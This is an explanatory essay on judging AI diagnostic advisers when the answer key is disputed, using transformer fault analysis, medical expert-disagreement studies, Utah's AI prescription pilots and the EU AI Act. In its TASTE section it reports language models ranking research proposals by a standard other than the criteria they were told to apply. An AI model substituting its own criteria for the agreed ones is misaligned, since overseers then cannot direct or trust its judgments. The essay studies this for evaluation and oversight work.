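Polling more models can lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

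If the errors of the seven gas methods used on T-18 had an average correlation of 0.4, then by the formula their agreement would provide about as much evidence as agreement between two independent methods. The real correlation could be higher or lower. Researchers could estimate it by running the methods on the inspected cases in the IEC database and counting how often each pair is wrong on the same case. However, the methods that engineers fitted to those cases would make fewer errors on them than on new ones.

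### What evaluators can do about shared errors

**Modeling the dependence.** If the evaluator in the three-method example knew that shared errors had added 0.03 to the covariance of A and B, subtracting that amount would recover the correct values of J. But subtracting 0.06 would give A a J of 0.69 and C a J of 0.70, which reverses their order. The overcorrected model can still fit all eight counts exactly if it splits the shared errors differently between faulty and sound units.

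Janes and Pepe argue that assumptions about dependence between tests should be justified by how the tests work. For transformers, the evaluator would at least have to consider that the gas methods may share errors with each other and with any AI that uses the same gas readings. The evaluator could then report the AI's accuracy under several plausible amounts of shared error. If the AI beats the current method under all of them, that result doesn't depend on knowing the exact amount.

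**A different kind of measurement can help.** Acoustic sensors and electrical tests do not depend on the oil sample, so a laboratory error or a leaking tap changer should affect them much less. But they cannot replace the gas methods for every fault. An acoustic sensor that detects discharges gives little information about an overheated joint, and all the tests may miss weak faults. The people who interpret the new measurement should not see the gas results first, or they may repeat the same mistake. As the acoustic sensor example showed, one independent test alongside two dependent ones can appear to be the worst of the three unless the model accounts for the dependence.

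Checking even a small percentage of cases against a gold standard makes the accuracy estimates depend little on how the methods' errors are assumed to be related, according to the US National Institutes of Health's *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard*, which summarizes work by Albert and Dodd.

In the three-method example, the most informative units to open would be the 93 or so out of 1,000 where A and B report a fault and C does not. The model that assumes independence implies that 98% of these are faulty, but with the shared errors, only 73% are. If the utility opened 20 of them at random, the chance of finding 17 or fewer faulty units would be about 1% if the model were right, but 94% with the shared errors.

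The utility should also open some of the 69 units that only C flags. Under the model, 3% of them would be faulty, but 15% actually are, and A and B both missed these faults.

Trusted examples can serve the same purpose for AI judges. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of them to measure the judges' accuracy and shared errors, and to choose a voting rule before applying it to new data. The set can contain some wrong labels. When the researchers reversed up to 10% of the labels, the average error correlation among their ten open-weight judges rose only from 0.21 to 0.23. But those judges made many real errors, and wrong labels would distort the result more for judges that are right over 90% of the time.

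The gap in transformer inspections is harder to fix, because both gas analysis and inspection can miss weak discharges. An inspector would then record a faulty transformer as sound, which would appear to confirm the methods' shared mistake.

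## Is there one right answer to find?

Several methods can share a mistake only if there is a right answer. The phrase "ground truth" suggests that there always is one. People in remote sensing have used the phrase since the 1960s, and *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* (2026) cites a definition from that field, which describes ground truth as information from direct measurement at ground level rather than from interpreting remote data. If two analysts disagree about a satellite image, someone can visit the site to check.

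Some disputes about transformers are like that, but others are not. Experts may disagree because:

- they lack information that would settle the matter;
- their categories divide a continuous scale at an arbitrary border;
- they apply different standards, for example of how much risk is acceptable.

| Dispute | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Were the loose bolts sparking? | missing information |
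| Was the hot spot in the leads T2 or T3? | an arbitrary border at 700 °C, and a temperature nobody measured |
| Is 15 ppm of acetylene abnormal? | different standards in the IEC and IEEE guides |

The overheated leads show how two sources of disagreement can combine. If the hot spot was at 500 °C, the Duval triangle's T3 was wrong, and a temperature sensor in the right place could have proved it. If it was at 690 or 710 °C, the disagreement was about a convention, the 700 °C threshold for T3.

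Whether a gas reading counts as "abnormal" depends on where people set the limit. The IEEE's limits are percentiles of past readings, so in a typical fleet of 1,000 transformers, about 100 would exceed a 90th-percentile limit for a given gas and about 50 would exceed a 95th-percentile limit. With better failure records, people could estimate how likely a transformer with 15 ppm of acetylene is to fail, but they would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

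### Missing information

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) tried to trace doctors' disagreement to its sources. HealthBench tests how well chatbots answer health questions. For part of it, 186 physicians judged whether replies met stated criteria, such as referring the user to emergency care when necessary. They made 60,896 yes-or-no judgements on 29,511 cases and disagreed in 22.5% of the cases.

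Only 2.4% of the variation in these judgements depended on which physician was judging, so few physicians were much stricter than the rest overall. Another 15.8% depended on the criterion. The remaining 81.8% is hard to interpret because it mixes real differences in quality between replies with disagreement about the same reply.

A more informative result comes from 8,526 cases in which other physicians had already agreed on what kind of uncertainty the conversation contained.

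| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06). Genuine medical ambiguity made no detectable difference, perhaps because doctors can agree that a question is open and that a reply handles it well.

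This only weakly supports collecting more information. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and nobody supplied the missing context and asked the physicians to judge again. Missing context can also lead to disagreement about standards, because physicians may differ on whether a chatbot should ask for details before answering. Criteria about seeking context had the highest rate of disagreement, at 30%.

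Some of the disagreement may be plain inconsistency. No physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Arbitrary borders

Doctors examine premature babies for "plus disease", in which blood vessels in the retina are abnormally wide and twisted. The diagnosis helps them decide which babies need treatment, but experts often disagree about it. *SmartPlus* (2025) attributes the disagreement mainly to experts using different cutoffs on a continuous range of severity.

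Two doctors could agree that one eye is worse than another but disagree about whether either has plus disease. In *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) therefore studied whether experts agree on relative severity, and proposed a more continuous score.

Gitau describes a similar problem in diagnosing multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The World Health Organization's criteria require at least 10% of cells to be a certain type of plasma cell, but plasma cells range gradually from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced doctors can classify the borderline ones differently. Suppose one doctor counts 47 such cells among 500, or 9.4%, and another accepts four more and gets 10.2%. They agree on 99% of the cells, but only the second count meets the threshold.

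Fault codes can distort an AI's score in the same way. If a hot spot is at 690 °C, an AI that estimates 710 °C gets the code wrong, while one that estimates 320 °C gets it right. Where the temperature is known, scoring the temperature estimate instead of the code avoids this distortion.

### Different standards

The strongest claim that experts can disagree without anyone being mistaken comes from psychiatry. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers that four language models gave to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences, then independently scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors.

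Their agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

The lowest figure was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer explained the AI's limits. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. According to interviews, the scores differed because C gave high scores only to answers that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

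Jafari and colleagues consider both positions clinically reasonable and argue that an average of the two scores represents neither. They doubt that more discussion would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a considered position. They did not test this, since the psychiatrists never discussed their final ratings.

The evaluator might remove part of this dispute by asking whether the answer includes a statement that it comes from an AI, since the psychiatrists would probably agree on that fact. Whether it should include one is a separate question about standards.

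Other parts of the study are weaker evidence for different standards. Psychiatrist B pointed out that raters had to imagine who was receiving the answer and might imagine different people, so some disagreement could come from missing information. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every factor in one place, but as the most harmful score on the potential harm factors in another. It treats C's high scores on those factors as part of a consistently strict outlook, but if 5 is best, C thought the answers were less harmful than the others did.

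Two oncologists also disagreed over standards in a study of cancer treatment. Molecular tumour boards are groups of specialists who choose drugs partly by the genetic changes in a patient's tumour. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 fictional lung-cancer cases to test whether AI can check such choices. The two oncologists independently labelled 50 of the cases and agreed on 34 (a kappa of 0.55). The researchers kept the 16 disagreements instead of resolving them.

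The first oncologist gave the same label as the researchers in all 50 cases. The second did so much less often for some labels than for others:

| Researchers' label for the proposed drug | Cases | Second oncologist agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 20 | 19 |
| Partially supported (a doctor must review it) | 10 | 8 |
| Supported | 10 | 6 |
| Insufficient information | 10 | 1 |

An AI that reproduced the researchers' labels would score 100% when graded against one oncologist's answers and 68% against the other's. The researchers chose 30 of the 50 cases because the AI systems they tested disagreed on them, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary cases.

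Seven of the 16 disagreements involved missing details, such as the patient's earlier treatment. Both oncologists could see that the details were missing, but one followed the study's definition, which required them, while the other considered the genetic evidence sufficient. In three more cases, they disagreed about whether an approved drug that might not be the best choice counted as "supported". Clearer instructions might have settled some of these disputes, and having the missing details would probably have settled others.

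Disagreement between experts doesn't excuse every AI error. Ten cases were labelled "partially supported", and both oncologists chose that label for eight of them. GPT-4o, an older language model, labelled all ten "unsupported" when it worked from a checklist.

### When the labels do not match the work

Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, found similar problems in the radiology department of a US hospital. They spent 11 months following 23 medically trained managers who were assessing five AI tools. All five tools had high published accuracy but disappointed the managers in local trials. The managers began to ask how the labels behind the published figures had been produced.

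To test a tool that reads mammograms, its developers had radiologists judge each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, so that the radiologists had the same information as the AI. In normal practice, radiologists always compare a new mammogram with earlier images, so the evaluation gave them less information than they would have in the clinic.

Another tool estimated the age of a child's bones from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists do this by comparing the X-ray with pictures in an atlas, but they use different atlases and methods. One manager wondered whether the AI had learned a different standard from the one the hospital's radiologists used.

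In their own trial of a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, the managers changed the label for an enlarged heart from "abnormal" to "normal". The best label depended on how they would use it, and they were using it to decide which patients should be seen first.

The managers decided to continue with three of the tools. They kept one that outlined brain tumours badly because one manager considered the existing way of measuring tumours "horrible". They were comparing the tool with current practice, as people who favour judging advice by the decisions it leads to recommend. Lebovitz and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the local trials, so readers can learn from their study how labels fail to match practice, but not how much the mismatch affects a score.

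### Do experts come together?

Discussion settled 88% of the disputes in Duggan and colleagues' chest X-ray study, but sleep specialists resolved a smaller share of theirs. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), each of 12 three-expert panels classified one patient's overnight recording of brain waves and other signals, assigning every half-minute to one of five sleep stages.

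At first, all three experts agreed on 56% of the 10,349 segments. They then took turns reviewing the disputed ones, reading each other's reasons without knowing who had written them. After three rounds, they agreed on 84% of all segments, but 37% of the original disputes (1,667 of 4,543) remained.

Experts were more likely to disagree at first if they had scaled the signals differently on their screens, but these disagreements were no more likely than others to last. Disputes about whether slow brain waves were present were the hardest to resolve. An expert who changes a display setting can see something they had missed, but deciding whether a faint wave counts may be a matter of where to set the threshold.

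Schaekermann and colleagues also cite a study of eye images by Krause and colleagues, in which group discussion detected disease better than majority vote. But agreement after discussion doesn't always mean accuracy. The sleep study had no comparison group that reviewed its answers without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Jafari and colleagues warn that agreement after long discussions can also reflect conformity. Cecil and Freedman, whose medical experts showed little agreement beyond chance, suggest treating an adjudicator's decision as another perspective rather than the final truth.

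### A practical test

An evaluator can investigate the source of a disagreement by trying to remove it. Suppose two engineers disagree about the faults in 120 transformers. The evaluator randomly divides these into three groups of 40 and has the engineers reconsider each group in a different way:

| What the engineers do | Still in dispute |
|---|---|
| Answer again separately, with nothing new | 34 of 40 |
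| Discuss the same evidence | 26 of 40 |
| Answer again separately, with a new oil sample and electrical tests | 10 of 40 |

The group that only takes a second look is necessary because people sometimes change their minds without a reason. In this invented example, new evidence reduces the share of unresolved disputes by 60 percentage points more than a second look does (95% interval 43 to 77). Discussion reduces it by 20 points more than a second look does, but the interval runs from about 2 to 38. Missing information is therefore probably the main problem.

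For the disputes that remain, the evaluator can ask the engineers to estimate the temperature or rank the transformers by severity. If they now agree, the border between the codes caused the disagreement. The evaluator can also ask what level of risk each engineer considers acceptable, then have both use the same level.

| Result | Likely source | Approach it favours |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence brings the engineers together | missing information | inspect the transformer, or estimate the hidden truth if that is impossible |
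| Discussion brings them together, and separate panels reach the same answer | overlooked evidence or a misapplied rule | let experts agree |
| They agree on the temperature or ranking but not on the code | arbitrary border | keep the disagreement in the score |
| They agree once they use the same level of acceptable risk | different standards | judge by the decision |

A latent class model is less suited to arbitrary borders because it assumes separate classes. When engineers apply different standards, a soft label can record that half of them consider a gas level abnormal, but not why. Scoring the decision requires each side to state the costs it assumes, so the evaluator can check whether the AI's advice is good under both sets of costs.

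If new evidence doesn't narrow the dispute, there may still be a right answer. Two engineers with only gas readings could argue indefinitely about whether a bolt was sparking, and a second oil sample might not help them. The evaluator should conclude that the dispute is about borders or standards only if the engineers can name the border or standard that divides them, or if the new evidence was strong enough to settle a question of fact.

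## How people can oversee advice they cannot check

An engineer who has to act today often has no time to find out why two diagnoses differ. Suppose an AI adviser reports arcing, the Duval triangle indicates a hot spot, and the Rogers ratios give no diagnosis. The AI may have detected a pattern that the older rules don't cover, or it may be wrong, and the engineer can't open the tank to check. The utility therefore has to choose a rule for such conflicts before it knows how good the AI is.

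### Four rules for a conflict

The fleet from the first section has 200 faulty units among 1,000, and the standard method has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. A better AI, at 95% for both, would contradict the method on 149 units if it made its errors independently of the method. Under the same assumption, a worse AI with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 80% would contradict it on 273.

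The table assumes that an engineer reviewing a conflict is right 70% of the time and that a second kind of test, such as an acoustic one, is right 90% of the time.

| Rule | Better AI: faults missed | Better AI: false alarms | Worse AI: faults missed | Worse AI: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the method in the standard | 30 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Follow the AI | 10 | 40 | 50 | 160 |
| An engineer decides every conflict | 13 | 38 | 27 | 78 |
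| A second kind of test decides | 5 | 15 | 14 | 37 |

Following the standard protects the utility from a bad AI but gives it no reason to buy a good one. Following the AI cuts missed faults by two thirds if the AI is better and raises them by two thirds if it is worse.

Escalating every conflict does reasonably well in both cases, but the results depend on the engineer. Always siding with the standard gives the results in the first row, and always siding with the AI gives those in the second. If the engineer has only the gas readings that the method and the AI have already used, 70% may be optimistic.

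The second test gives the best results with either AI, but it is the most expensive rule and works only for faults it can detect. A utility can save money by testing only when the two diagnoses fall on opposite sides of its action threshold.

A rule for handling conflicts cannot catch mistakes that the AI and the method share. If the AI has learned to imitate the method, there are no conflicts, and every row of the table would show 30 missed faults and 80 false alarms. A perfect AI would contradict this method on 110 units, so a low conflict rate may mean that the AI is imitating the method. The utility should therefore also apply the second test to a few randomly chosen units on which the AI and the method agree.

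The test results also show which AI is more reliable. In 30 tested conflicts, the test would match the better AI's answer about 20 times and the worse AI's about 11 times. Picking the AI with more matches would identify the better one more than nine times in ten, as long as the test's errors are independent of both AIs. So a utility could start by testing every conflict and test fewer later.

### When the reviewer relies on the AI

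Escalation assumes that the reviewer adds something to the AI's answer. Baltay and colleagues' experiment with knee X-rays gives some evidence on this, because the students recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's. Students switched their diagnosis more often on the 23 doubtful images, where the expert panel could not say what the right answer was (142 of about 1,170 answers, or 12%), than on the 27 clear ones (101 of about 1,380, or 7%).

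These were high-school students, and trained engineers may be harder to sway. But when methods conflict, an engineer is in a similar position, because the evidence gives them little reason to resist a confident suggestion.

The answer key determines whether switching to the AI's answer counts as over-reliance. Nobody can tell whether the students were right to follow the AI on the doubtful images.

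Professionals can also rely on an AI too little. In the trial of GPT-4 that Sánchez reviewed, doctors who could use the model did much worse on written cases than the model alone. The researchers could see this loss of accuracy because they had a scoring key for the cases, but nobody would have noticed it in a fleet without inspection results.

A utility can plant test cases to measure how much its engineers rely on AI diagnoses, even if it doesn't know the true condition of its own transformers. It could take 20 transformers that inspectors have already opened, attach a wrong AI diagnosis to each, and mix them into the engineers' queue. If an engineer accepts 12 of the 20, the review provides little protection. The utility would also need to plant some correct diagnoses, because otherwise an engineer who rejected everything would look like an excellent reviewer.

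Asking engineers to write down their own diagnosis before they see the AI's is an easier safeguard. It preserves a record of their independent judgment, though they may still switch to the AI's diagnosis.

### Staged review in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI products under temporary rules, and in October 2026 it approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of oversight. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions after it makes them until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The state added pilots for prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy plans at the same time (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests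 AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026).

Close review makes sense at the start, when people know least about how the AI performs. But even if each patient gets one prescription and the physician notices every mistake, reviewing 100 patients can reliably reveal only common errors.

| Share of prescriptions with a serious error | Chance of seeing one in the first 100 | Chance of seeing one in the first 500 |
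|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

The review is harder to interpret if physicians differ among themselves. Suppose the AI makes five mistakes in 500 prescriptions. The reviewers catch four of them and also object to 5% of the other 495 because they would have chosen something else. They raise about 29 objections in total, about 25 of them to acceptable prescriptions. A perfect AI would also have received about 25, and the difference between 25 and 29 could easily be due to chance. The objection rate would mostly measure how much the reviewers' habits differ from the AI's.

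Results from an earlier Utah pilot suggest that this is a practical problem. In the pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, Stanford's summary of a commentary by Michelle Mello, describes a similar schedule, in which physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months.

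The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

The second physician approved about two thirds of the renewals the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare attributes this to expected disagreement between reviewers, which is plausible. However, no second review is reported for the renewals the first physician approved, and reviewing only the questioned ones again can raise the approval rate but not lower it.

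Suppose the second physician had reviewed everything and was as strict overall as the first. Of every 1,000 renewals, the counts would be:

| | Second approves | Second questions |
|---|---|---|
| First approves | 850 | 60 |
| First questions | 60 | 30 |

The approval rate is 97% (91% + 6%) if one physician's approval is enough, and 85% if both must approve. The physicians agree on 88% of renewals, but kappa is only 0.27 because nearly all their answers are approvals. The AI's performance is the same under either approval rate, and choosing between them means deciding how to treat the physicians' disagreement.

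The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew "overly cautious". Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. If reviewers differ in how much risk they accept, tuning the AI to these physicians' objections would build one group's standard into it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April it called for the state to suspend it. The state has since formed a working group with the board.

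A better review would give a random sample of all decisions, including the approved ones, to two physicians who work separately and see the patient's details before they see the AI's choice. How often they agree with each other would provide a baseline for how often they agree with the AI.

A utility that copied Utah's stages should count conflicts instead of transformers. With the better AI in the worked example, only about 15 of the first 100 transformers would involve conflicts, and the adviser could move to lighter supervision after a long run of easy agreements, before anyone had tested it on a hard case.

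### The same problem in AI safety research

AI developers want AI to help with AI safety research, including judging which projects are worth doing. Nobody can look up the right answers to such judgments, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models predict experts' preferences.

Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues then kept only preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion and where the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs of proposals, each labelled with one researcher's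 preference.

Other researchers agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. This estimate covers 85 pairs and often combines scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, plus or minus about 10 percentage points. None of the other 18 models did clearly better or worse than chance, though seven scored below 50%, the lowest at 41%.

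The comparison with humans is less direct than it looks. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers had talked to each other and the models had not. One of the benchmark's creators replied that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked to each other.

A score below 50% on a two-way choice is often just bad luck. Someone who tossed a coin for all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in most attempts, so a score of 45% is not evidence of judgement worse than guessing.

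A model that scores too low for chance to explain must be following some preference that runs against the labels. Baig and colleagues found that models often based their choice on how well a proposal answered the research question, although both the models and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. In 18 of the pairs, both proposals answered the same question, and 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% on these. Fable 5 scored 31%, compared with 69% on the other 74 pairs. When the question was hidden, five leading models improved by an average of 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs.

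On those pairs, then, much of the failure came from the models applying a different standard from the stated criteria they were asked to use. A person who thinks proposals should answer the question might prefer the models' choices, but an overseer who can't get an AI to use the agreed criteria has a problem whichever criteria are better.

Another possibility is that the model is right and the labels are wrong. Suppose a model matches the labels on 40 of 100 pairs. To be right on 77 pairs, it would have to be right on at least 37 of the 60 where it contradicts the labels, so the labels would have to be wrong on at least 37. Anyone who defends a below-chance model this way has to argue that the experts were wrong on more than a third of the pairs they felt surest about.

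The evidence for Fable 5 is more direct. Most of the other researchers' scores supported the label on 63 pairs and opposed it on 16. If doubtful labels were the main reason for the model's low score, it should have done much better on the 63 pairs than on the 16. It scored 64% on the 63 and 56% on the 16, so disputed labels explain only a small part of its shortfall.

In the experts' recorded discussions, one researcher had misread the proposal in 17% of disputes, which more care could have prevented. In 23%, the researchers disagreed about what would work, which only an experiment could settle, and in 21% they weighed importance, feasibility and novelty differently. Asking several AI judges would not settle these disputes, because the judges' errors tend to be correlated.

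### What the law and the reporting rules require

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating the electricity supply. According to the Act's preamble, such components directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure, or people and property, but the infrastructure can function without them.

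Whether this covers a transformer adviser depends on its use. An AI that disconnects a transformer when it detects arcing probably qualifies, since its purpose is to prevent a fire or an explosion. An AI that only suggests which oil samples an engineer should look at first probably does not. An adviser that warns engineers of dangerous faults falls between the two. The Act also exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, but the supplier must document why the exemption applies.

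The supplier of a high-risk system must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state in the instructions for use what that level is and how it was measured. The Act sets no minimum percentage and does not specify which answers count as correct. A supplier could therefore truthfully report 99% agreement with one interpretation method.

The duties on human oversight are more specific. The supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and override or stop the system. The utility must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer who can override the AI but has no other evidence about the transformer might satisfy the wording of these duties without being able to correct many mistakes.

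The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until 2 December 2027 at the latest. Utilities and suppliers should check the date in force when they sign a contract. Even with a postponement, they would still have to decide which answer key to use.

Medical researchers have more detailed rules for describing the answer key. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) extends a general guideline from 2015 to cover AI. It has 40 items, of which 14 are new for AI and four are revised, according to a mapping in the protocol of the *AUDIT-AI* study. Researchers must state, for example, what the test is for and how it will fit into existing work.

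The 2015 guideline already covered the main points about the reference standard. It asks authors to:

- describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to repeat it;
- explain why they chose it, if there were alternatives;
- say whether the people who applied it had seen the result of the test under study;
- explain how they handled unclear and missing results.

Several of the transformer papers discussed earlier would fail the first or last of these items. But the guideline covers what authors report, not the quality of their answer key, so a study scored against a single weak method could follow every item. The guideline is also written for medicine, so a utility that wants the same information about a transformer adviser would have to ask for it in the contract.

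### An honest accuracy statement

A supplier that wanted to be open about a disputed answer key might write something like this, with invented figures:

The supplier tested version 3.1 on oil samples from 400 transformers at four utilities. None of the samples had been used to build or tune the adviser. The 2022 IEC ratios gave a single diagnosis for 310 samples, and the adviser gave the same one for 236 of them (76%). Utilities later opened 48 of the 400 transformers, 36 because of a suspected fault and 12 as a random sample of units leaving service. The adviser's conclusion matched the inspectors' finding in 37 of the 48 (77%, 95% interval 63% to 87%). The adviser had contradicted the IEC ratios on 15 of the 48. Inspectors' findings supported the adviser in nine of these, the ratios in four, and neither in two. Nobody knows how many faults the adviser missed in the other 352 transformers.

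The 76% measures agreement with a named edition of a named method, while the 77% measures accuracy against physical evidence. A perfect adviser might score below 76% on agreement. The 77% comes mostly from transformers that already looked suspicious, so it may not hold for the rest of a fleet.

If the key had come from a panel, the statement would need to include the number of experts, what they saw, and how often they agreed before any discussion. If the supplier had corrected the score with a statistical model, the statement would need to include the range of results under different assumptions about shared errors.

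The figures for the 15 contradictions are the most useful to an engineer facing a conflict. In 13 of them, either the adviser or the ratios were right, and the adviser was right in nine of those 13 (69%). The 95% interval runs from 39% to 91%, so these inspections do not yet show that engineers should follow the adviser over the standard.
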